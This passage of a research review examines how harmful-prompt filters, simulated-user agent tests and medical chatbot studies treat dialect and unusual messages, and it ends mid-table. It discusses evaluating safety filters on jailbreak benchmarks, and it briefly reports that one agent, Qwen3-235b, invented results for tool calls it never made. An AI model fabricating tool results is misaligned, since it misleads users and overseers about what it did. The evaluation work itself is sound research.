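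The researchers also trained their own filters. Those trained only on standard English had an average accuracy of 95%, but their worst-group score was 68%. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data (about 40 prompts), the average gap in false alarms between dialects and standard English fell from 11.5 points to less than 0.2.

This is encouraging, but the task was artificially easy. The harmless prompts all came from one source and the harmful ones from another, and the same model rewrote the dialect prompts used for training and testing. Several filters scored above 99.9%, which no filter achieves on real messages. A filter for real users would probably need more examples, written by those users.

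### Treating unusual messages as dangerous

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose a filter that learns what safe messages look like and flags whatever differs from them, whereas most filters learn what harmful messages look like. They argue that attackers keep inventing new prompts, so a catalogue of known attacks is always out of date. An attack has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a weakness, so a filter that recognises ordinary language could catch new attacks.

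The filter, called T3, starts with about 40,000 safe examples. Three models convert every text into an embedding. For each new message, T3 calculates four measures of its position relative to the safe examples, such as whether it lies within the small region around any of them. A statistical model trained only on safe text combines the measures into a score for how unusual the message is.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold so that T3 caught 95% of the harmful texts in a benchmark, then counted false alarms. One version of T3 had a false-alarm rate of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on another hate-speech dataset. They compare these rates with 75.2% and 61.7% for a filter called DuoGuard. But their results also include stronger competitors, such as Perspective API, which had a rate of 10.7% on the second dataset and a lower rate than T3 on a third, Civil Comments (14.1% versus 17.2%).

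T3 did worse on prompts written to obtain dangerous help from a chatbot. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in each dataset, the same version had false-alarm rates of 17% on AdvBench, 45% on JailbreakBench and 88% on XSTest. The safe texts came from the same collection each time, so the rates differ because the threshold moved. A service normally has to choose one threshold for all kinds of harm, and the one that gives 2% false alarms would catch far fewer than 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest.

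The false-alarm rates also depend on whose messages count as typical. T3's safe examples came in equal parts from three public English collections. A language model generated the instructions in Alpaca, employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. For most benchmarks, the safe texts used to count false alarms came from held-out parts of the same collections. A rate of 2% therefore means that T3 seldom flags new text like its safe examples. It does not measure how often T3 would flag a message such as "frige died last nite. milk warm. stil safe??"

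T3's results in 14 languages raise the same difficulty. Ganguly and colleagues report that it detected harmful text about equally well in all of them, although its safe examples were in English. A filter that flagged every German message would also detect all harmful German, so only tests on harmless German messages can show whether T3 flags messages because they are harmful or because they are in German.

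The mathematics behind the method does not distinguish harm from rarity either. One of the four measures, coverage, records whether any safe example is closer to a new message than its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new messages. With large samples, average coverage approaches

1 − E[exp(−λkr)]

Here λ is the number of safe examples divided by the number of new messages. For each new message, r is how common that kind of message is among the safe examples relative to the new ones, and E is the average over all new messages. If λk is 5, coverage is 99% for a kind of message that is equally common in both sets (r = 1) and 39% for a kind that is ten times rarer among the safe examples than among the new messages (r = 0.1). Ganguly and colleagues use the formula to show that T3 can detect harmful messages, but harm is not a term in the formula, so a harmless style with r = 0.1 also has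 a coverage of 39%.

Embeddings, which are meant to represent meaning, could reduce this problem if they place a dialect message close to its standard equivalent, but the image-filter audit gives some reason to doubt that they do. In that audit, CLIP gave harmless Chicano English prompts an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, barely above the 0.56 between two different standard prompts on the same general subject. T3 uses other embedding models, which may do better.

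The closest test of harmless but unusual messages was OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky. T3 wrongly flagged 22% or 25% of them, depending on the version, compared with 15% for a version of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta. These prompts are unusual in content more than in style, but the results show that T3 can flag harmless messages much more often than in its best results on other tests.

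Adding other people's writing to the safe examples is an obvious remedy, and it may not take many examples, since T3 performed well on most benchmarks with 500. The examples would need careful selection. When Ganguly and colleagues used a collection of supposedly safe text that contained a lot of abuse, neither T3 nor any other method they tried did better than chance.

### How an overall rate hides a group

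Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 harmless messages, 2% of them from one group of users. Its filter wrongly flags 5% of that group's messages and 1% of everyone else's.

| | Harmless messages | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1.08% | 10,800 |

The overall false-alarm rate of 1.08% is almost the same as the rate for people outside the group. Yet the group receives about 9% of the false alarms while sending only 2% of the harmless messages.

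Reading through false alarms might not reveal the problem either. In a random sample of 50, about 5 would come from the group. That would not seem odd to a reviewer who did not know that the group sent only 2% of messages. The developer has to calculate the false-alarm rate separately for each group or style, which requires knowing which messages belong to each one.

Raising the threshold for everyone until the group's rate reached 1% would let more harmful messages through, including those aimed at the group. Training the filter on more of the group's harmless messages could avoid this, but the developer would have to check that it still caught harmful messages written in the same style.

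## Simulated users in longer conversations

Paired prompts and filter audits cover only the first message, but people usually write again to add a detail, correct a misunderstanding or ask what an answer meant. To test a system over several turns, researchers often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system. Unlike a list of prompts written beforehand, a simulated user can respond to whatever the system says, and using one costs far less than recruiting people.

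Suppose the owner of the broken refrigerator asks for help with dinner for a guest who has a nut allergy, and mentions two messages later that the refrigerator failed overnight. By then, a model may have lost track of the allergy and suggest a walnut sauce. It may also plan the meal around the chicken in the refrigerator without asking how long the chicken has been warm. If she replies "no the OTHER chicken, freezer", the model has to work out what it misunderstood and correct the plan. A single prompt can show whether a model asks a question, but not how it uses the answer.

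Spreading a request over several messages can by itself make models perform much worse. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 15 leading models scored about 39% lower on average when the same instructions arrived over several turns instead of in one prompt. The drop is relative, so a score of 80 would fall to about 49. It happened mainly because the models became less reliable as the conversation went on.

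### How a simulated user is built

Most studies in this section use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a simulated user talks to an agent. The agent is a language model that can call software tools, for example to look up an order or change a reservation. The simulated user has a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and facts that the agent can learn only by asking. It may also have traits, such as impatience, and it needs a rule for when to stop. At the end, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state, so the main test of success does not rely on another model to judge the conversation.

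*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to simulate the user. At each turn, the model received the user's goal, its instructions and the conversation so far, and wrote the next message. A simulated user may end the conversation before it has mentioned everything, so the researchers split the goal into pieces of information. A second component tracked which pieces the user had conveyed and, if the user tried to leave early, made sure the rest were delivered. Another component kept the user in the conversation while the agent still had something to do or needed a confirmation. GPT-4o-mini then checked each conversation, and the researchers reran any in which the agent had not received all the necessary information.

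These checks are the equivalent of meaning preservation for a whole conversation. They ensure that the agent doesn't fail because the user withheld something. But they also exclude simulated users who forget a detail and never mention it, as real customers sometimes do.

### Four kinds of difficult user

Shim and colleagues took their four behaviours from marketing research on difficult customers, studies of open-ended conversation, and records of real chats with language models. They generated each behaviour as follows.

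- For unavailable requests, GPT-4.1-mini read the goal and added three wishes that the agent's tools could not fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- For digression, GPT-4o-mini wrote unrelated questions, opinions and remarks to suit a randomly chosen persona, and the simulator merged them with the user's ordinary messages. If the agent ignored a digression, the user complained.
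- Impatience began when the agent reported a failure, or had not finished although it had all the information. The user then insulted, threatened or hurried the agent. Each further trigger made an outburst more likely, and after the first one the user stayed cynical to the end.
- For incomplete messages, the simulator either shortened the user's text in the manner of very brief messages from real chat records ("Book train, 2") or cut it off at a random point ("I want to res"). The tracking component marked any lost information as unsent, so that the user supplied it later.

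The researchers tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about travel and restaurants. They ran each task four times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Agent and benchmark | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
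| GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b, MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-235b, τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b, MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
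| Qwen3-30b, τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70b, MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70b, τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Digression lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points. Averaging the other results in the same way gives relative falls of about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable requests and 11% for impatience. These agents are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and the most capable of them, GPT-4.1-mini, lost the least.

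GPT-4.1-mini's score on τ-bench hardly changed when messages were incomplete (from 45.5% to 45.4%). Each figure comes from 628 conversations. If we treat these as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 5.6 points to a gain of about 5.4, so the result rules out a 10-point loss but is still consistent with a 4-point loss.

When users requested things that its tools could not do, Qwen3-235b more often invented results for tool calls it had never made. In MultiWOZ, where agents had to look up the instructions for their tools, incomplete messages led them to make up settings that the tools did not have. Every agent apologised much more often to impatient users. Apologies use up turns, and each agent had only 30 steps for calling tools and replying.

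The step limit complicates the result for digression. GPT-4.1-nano ignored the users' digressions most often, so it received the most complaints and ran out of steps more often. Ignoring a talkative customer can annoy her, but the size of this loss depends on how readily the simulated user complains and where the researchers set the limit.

Two behaviours together were harder to handle. With users who both digressed and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. When the researchers described these behaviours in the simulated user's instructions, without the extra components, it fell only to 87.6%. The difficulty of a test can therefore depend on the software that simulates the user, even when the description of the user is the same.

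Training on difficult conversations helped the small model Qwen2.5-3b cope with difficult users. After training only on cooperative conversations, it completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative users, but 61.2% with users who made unavailable requests and 73.0% with those who sent incomplete messages. Adding conversations with all four difficult behaviours to the training raised the last two figures to 85.7% and 78.4%. The same simulator supplied the users for training and testing, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to people.

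Nine annotators compared these users with the ones that had only a description to follow, and preferred the fuller simulator about 70% of the time. This comparison doesn't show how closely either simulator resembles a person. The digressive user, in particular, represents only people who raise a new topic and expect a reply to it. It doesn't cover people like the woman who mentioned her sister and Lisbon before asking about the milk, who wanted only one answer.

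### Personality scores as instructions

Other simulators start from a personality instead of a behaviour. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at PayPal that gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 on five traits widely used in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The system turns each score into an instruction at one of five levels. For example, a user with agreeableness below 0.2 is "competitive, skeptical, challenging", and one above 0.8 is "highly accommodating, conflict-averse". These personas shape a whole conversation, whereas earlier experiments used personas to reword single prompts.

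Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent running on GPT-5.2 with four customer personas (impatient, analytical, aggressive and anxious). They ran 19 combinations of persona and task once each, and LLM judges scored the conversations. Two conversations failed, one with the impatient customer and one with the aggressive customer, both on a request to fetch recent transactions. They conclude that personality predicts failure as assessed by the judges.

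Their own reruns do not support a stronger claim. They ran every combination 16 more times and recorded only whether the agent completed the task. On the request for transactions, it succeeded in all 16 runs with the impatient customer, 15 with the analytical one and 14 with the aggressive one. If two failures fell at random among 32 runs, both would land in the same group of 16 nearly half the time, so the difference between the impatient and aggressive customers could easily be luck. The reruns also used a different model as the customer, so their results are harder to compare with the original ones.

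The reruns are more informative about consistency. Agarwal and colleagues use a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded c times in n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k runs from n. An agent with 14 successes in 16 runs has an estimated success rate of 88% on a single attempt, but only a 23% chance of getting through eight in a row. This matters to someone who has to use the same service every week.

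It is doubtful that these simulated customers resemble real ones. A person who scores low on agreeableness on a questionnaire does not necessarily write rudely to a payment company, and nobody has checked whether an agent responds to such a person as it does to the matching persona. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and call their personas "controlled, reproducible stress profiles rather than validated human proxies".

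### When the simulated user makes the mistake

A simulated user may also fail to follow its instructions. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) read 50 airline conversations from τ-bench in which GPT-4o played the customer, and compared every message with the instructions. In 11 conversations (22%), the customer departed from them by volunteering something too early, contradicting an instruction, leaving out a detail or misreading the task. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

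Some of these departures did no harm, but others could make an agent fail even if it made no mistake. Shim and colleagues added a tracking component that should catch missing details, but they did not design it to catch a user who contradicts the instructions.

Researchers have devised several sets of measures for judging simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether these measures can detect a bad simulated user by planting ten defects. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on something like a website or a game, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play each person's part with a different agent. They then repeated this with one defect at a time. One defect gave the user a contrasting writing style, another changed the language, and others replaced the goal, removed the user's requirements or told the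 user to approve broken work.

Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected six, five and six of the ten defects. All three sets missed a user who favoured one agent over the others. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' measures detected all ten, partly because they designed them in response to these gaps. The standard for detection was also lenient, since a set only needed one of its scores to fall reliably.

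The swapped writing style is the defect most relevant to unusual messages, and one of the earlier sets did not detect it. The new measure of persona scored the faithful replay higher in 70% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%. This measure is much too weak to filter a set of simulations. For defects in individual replays, a threshold that removed 95% of the defective ones would also discard 90% of the sound ones.

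Simulated users can behave differently from the real users they imitate even when nobody has deliberately introduced a defect. One real user, a self-described "complete begineer", wanted to start a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history. The simulated version chose internet mysteries instead and asked for a matching logo in well-punctuated sentences. This replay still got full scores on two earlier measures of keeping to the user's goal. In another session, a real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while the simulated user named the line of code at fault and said how to fix it. Doing well with only the simulated version doesn't show that a model can help someone who describes the symptom.

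### Simulated users compared with people

The most direct way to test simulated users is to give them and people the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks in τ-bench, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and varied less from one another. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent higher.

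In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated users represent speakers of different Englishes equally well. They recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE in the United States, and English speakers in India, Kenya and Nigeria, aiming for about 40 people per group. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

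To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels according to how often the agent had succeeded with a GPT-4o user in five runs:

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

| Group | Success rate with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
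|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but only 22 of them spoke AAVE. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

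The calibration errors are probably overestimated for every group. A task that the agent completes one time in five has a 33% chance of failing in all five simulated runs, which would give it a predicted success rate of 0%. People who tried it would then appear to do better than predicted, but so would a second batch of simulated users. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look easier than they are. This effect cannot explain the gap between the dialects, because both groups worked from the same pool of tasks. A single simulated user also could not match both groups, because their success rates differ by 11 points.

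The study does not show that dialect caused the gap, because the groups also differed in race and each person wrote freely. One clue to the cause is that the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of AAVE (39.0% of tasks) than for speakers of Standard American English (25.2%). Rerunning the conversations with the AAVE speakers' messages rewritten in standard English would help show how much the wording contributed.

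Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. People were responsible for 62% of their failed conversations, often because they misunderstood something or did only part of the task. The experiment itself may have caused some of these errors, since participants were following written instructions about somebody else's order and could miss a requirement more easily than if they were buying something they wanted.

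Results also depend on which model plays the user. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% across all the shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference is as large as most of the losses on τ-bench that Shim and colleagues attribute to difficult behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain the difference. A tester who used only one simulator would not have noticed the difference.

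### What a simulated failure is worth

Simulation makes it practical to search many conversations for candidate failures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten models, far more than researchers could run with human participants. Their LLM judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases that the experts reviewed, so a tester still has to read the conversations that a judge flags.

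How realistic a simulated user is often doesn't affect whether a failure is worth fixing. An agent that invents the result of a tool call when a simulated user asks for a window seat has a fault that matters because many real customers make the same request. But an agent that runs out of steps while a simulated customer complains for the fourth time may have failed only because of how the researchers wrote the customer.

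Developers can also use simulated users to make rough comparisons of systems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of real users and by those of simulated users. The best of six simulators put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did. A different simulator imitated individual users most faithfully, so a developer may need one simulator for ranking systems and another for studying how people write.

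Simulation cannot establish how often a group of people encounters failures. If an agent fails in 30 of 1,000 simulated conversations, the 3% failure rate describes the mixture of users that the tester chose to simulate. Instructing the model to play an AAVE speaker would not solve this. Seshadri and colleagues cite research in which such instructions often failed to bring models closer to the group or relied on harmful stereotypes. The practice also raises moral objections, covered in a later section. The researchers found the 11-point gap between dialects because they recruited speakers of both.

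## Studies with clinicians and members of the public

When rewording a prompt changes a model's answer, the change is a fault only if a competent reader would have given both versions the same answer. If someone says in a hedged way that their refrigerator has failed, and a careful friend would ask whether it really had, a model may reasonably ask too. A model's confusion can also be excused if the message confuses people just as often, because the message itself is hard to understand.

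In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of patient narratives by having a language model describe 3,600 sets of symptoms at three levels of "noise". One patient has easily irritated skin and dented nails, and the correct diagnosis is psoriasis. The noisiest version of her story adds itching, hives, the pollen season and a new cat, so a doctor who read it might well suspect an allergy.

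After training on clean descriptions, BERT, ClinicalBERT and Flan-T5 scored 97% to 98% on clean descriptions and 79% to 87% on the noisiest ones. No doctors read the descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models and how much to noise that would have made the text hard for doctors to understand too. These models are small and old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current chatbots would do.

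Most studies that include a human comparison come from medicine, where trained readers are available and bad advice does obvious harm. Replacing those readers with LLM judges would be cheaper but risky. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could distinguish complete answers to patients from answers that left out something important. The judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

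### Medical students and models reading the same cases

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same reworded cases. They began with 200 cases: 50 summaries of cancer patients with a question from each patient, 50 health questions from Reddit, and 100 formal case descriptions, many from medical exams. They excluded conditions that depend on the patient's sex.

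For the first two groups, Llama-3-8B produced four new versions of each case. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and one added "colourful" language such as "wow" and "really". For the exam cases, GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on the case, then summarised the patient's replies. With the originals, this made 800 texts.

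Thirty-six US medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, read the texts in April and May 2025. Three students judged each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Four models that have since been superseded, GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med, answered the same questions.

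The models were much more cautious than the students. They almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended a test or referral. The researchers also report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students, while changes of format affected the students more.

The first half of this asymmetry rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the reworded one:

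MI = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the share of cases with answer a to the original and answer b to the new version, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. The researchers treat higher mutual information as a sign of more stable decisions, but it is also low whenever nearly every case gets the same answer. Suppose a model recommends managing at home in 2 cases out of 100 and gives the same answer to both versions of every case. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. Students who recommend managing at home in 40 of the 100 cases and change their answer in 20, ten in each direction, score 0.26 bits. The students would look more stable than the model, although only they changed any answers.

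The real models gave almost the same answer throughout on two of the three questions, so their low scores are weak evidence that style influenced them more than it influenced the students. Comparing each group's flip rate with how often its answers change when the text stays the same would show whether it did.

The evidence on format is better. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the originals, and recommended tests and other resources 20% less often. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. Students often disagreed about the same text, but disagreement alone would not shift their answers in one direction.

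This result doesn't show whether the students or the models responded better, because Gourabathina and colleagues did not score any of the answers as right or wrong. If the GPT-4 "doctor" never asked about a symptom, the summary would omit it, and a competent reader should recommend less care for what looks like a milder case. The researchers offer such omissions as one explanation. A model that sends almost every patient for tests would give the same answer whether or not the summary included the symptom.

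### Typing errors and tone in patient messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, June 2025) did have correct answers for many of its cases. It used about 200 messages from the same two collections of patient questions and changed each in nine ways. Llama-3-8B again altered gender and tone, and a simple program made the other five changes: typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals and all lower case.

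GPT-4, the two Llama-3 models and a smaller version of Palmyra-Med answered each message at least three times. Llama-3-8B then extracted the recommendations from these answers on the same three questions. The correct recommendations came from clinicians' responses for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit ones.

The researchers also measured how often a model's advice changed when it received the same message again, and subtracted this rate from their results. The table therefore shows only the additional changes and errors, in percentage points, averaged over the models and both collections.

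| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home | Wrongly not advised to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
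| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is also the change most likely to have altered the content. Those rewrites were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and there was no neutral rewrite by Llama-3-8B for comparison. The simple program's edits are better evidence about the effect of form, because a program that adds spaces cannot drop a symptom. These edits still changed the advice on managing at home in an additional 5% to 7% of cases. Typing errors did less damage than this suggests, since they raised the two kinds of error by less than 2 points each, and the increase in the last column was not statistically significant.

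Overall accuracy on these messages did not change. If more patients wrongly received too little care, other errors must have become less common, presumably unnecessary visits and tests. Average accuracy does not show this change because it counts both kinds of error equally, although most people would accept several unnecessary appointments to avoid one missed emergency.

After most changes, the models were also more likely to wrongly advise women than men against seeing a clinician. With extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for women than for men. Advice on managing at home varied more for men, but women more often received it when they needed care. But the men and women in the data had different complaints, which may explain some of these gaps. Swapping the gender within a case avoids this problem, and it increased wrong advice to manage at home by 5 points.

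Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, most of them presented through simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, and by 5 to 9 points for every change in every format. Oddly, capital letters reduced accuracy about as much as typing errors or a change of gender. A difference in procedure between the original and altered runs might explain part of such a uniform drop, though the paper doesn't identify one.

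### Asking whether a treatment works

Patients also phrase questions in ways that reveal the answer they expect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 6,614 pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of relevant clinical trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion.

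A model's answers agreed 72.0% of the time when the framing differed, compared with 76.2% when it answered the positive question twice. Framing therefore accounts for about 4 points of disagreement, and almost 24 points arise with no change in wording. In four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing one view, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%.

Plain language made no significant difference, which is some reassurance for people who don't know medical terms. However, the plain questions were sometimes less specific. For example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The trial summaries supplied the missing detail here, but a chatbot that had to search for its own evidence might find trials of a different treatment.

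No doctors answered these questions, although a human comparison would help in studying framing. A good doctor would say more about a drug's harms when asked "Is it dangerous?" than when asked "Is it safe?", because the first question is a request to hear about them, but the doctor's conclusion about the drug should be the same. Yun and colleagues compared conclusions, but a judge that reads only a short answer may mistake a difference in emphasis for a difference in conclusion.

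### How people write to a chatbot

All the wordings so far came from templates, programs or models. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) examined real messages from Amazon customers, some sent to human agents and some to chatbots based on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for range of vocabulary. Scores for clarity, informativeness and emotion did not differ significantly.

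If people generally write this way to machines, training a chatbot on old conversations with human staff creates a distribution shift for all customers. The comparison does not prove that the chatbot caused the change in style, because customers who reached a human agent may have had different problems or already tried the chatbot.

Zhang and Yu also tested two remedies on identifying what a customer wants. They trained Mistral-7B on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. Then they added two rewrites of every training message, one terse ("paris next month. flights hotels?") and one elaborately polite. Training on all three versions raised accuracy by 2.9% in relative terms. Training on only the terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, and training on only the polite ones lowered it by 1.8%.

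Zhang and Yu conclude that variety in the training data helps, but the combined set was also three times as large as the others. Training on three versions of each message in a single style would have shown whether variety or quantity mattered. The gain is also small. They do not publish the underlying scores, but if the original accuracy was 80%, it rose to about 82.3%.

The other remedy was to have Claude rewrite customers' messages in the style of the training data before the model processed them. This lowered accuracy by 1.9%. The researchers suggest that rewriting removed small cues to what the customer wanted, just as "correcting" a habitual "be" would remove the sense that something happens regularly.

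### The public with a chatbot and a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let people write whatever they liked. Their randomised study at Oxford recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 to resemble the national population, so the results bear on how people in general communicate with chatbots.

Each participant received up to two of ten medical scenarios, written in the second person ("You have a persistent headache…"). They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to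 decide what mattered.

Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
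|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who used their usual methods, did about as well at choosing the level of care, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

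#### Where the conversations broke down

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own and 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants named one in less than 35% of their final answers. To see why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

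The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were incidental to the scenario. Another recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Paired prompts can detect this last kind of failure.

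The second drop, of at least 34 points, happened after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could tell them. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

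The scoring probably exaggerates the loss on conditions, because an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could easily have named more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one. The models alone were right 56% of the time on average and the participants about 43%, which is still a substantial loss.

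Participants also described an illness they had only read about. Real patients can check whether their neck is stiff, but they may be frightened or in pain, so the study could overstate or understate how much people leave out. Newer models may ask better questions, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they do. Exam scores wouldn't tell us either, because in several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients also did better than the real participants.

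### Small effects of wording and large losses in use

Rewording changed a few percent of answers in most of these experiments, while the Oxford participants lost at least 12 points on the level of care and perhaps 60 on conditions. These results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. A good rewording test keeps every fact the model needs, so it excludes the most common problem in the Oxford transcripts, which was that messages left out important facts. It also ends before anyone has to act on the answer.

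An invented example shows how the effects combine. Suppose a model names the right condition for 95% of complete messages in standard English and 93% of those in another style. Three in ten users leave out a decisive symptom, and for their messages the figures fall to 40% and 38%. Half of the users who receive a correct suggestion then adopt it.

| | Standard English | Other style |
|---|---|---|
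| Complete message | 95% | 93% |
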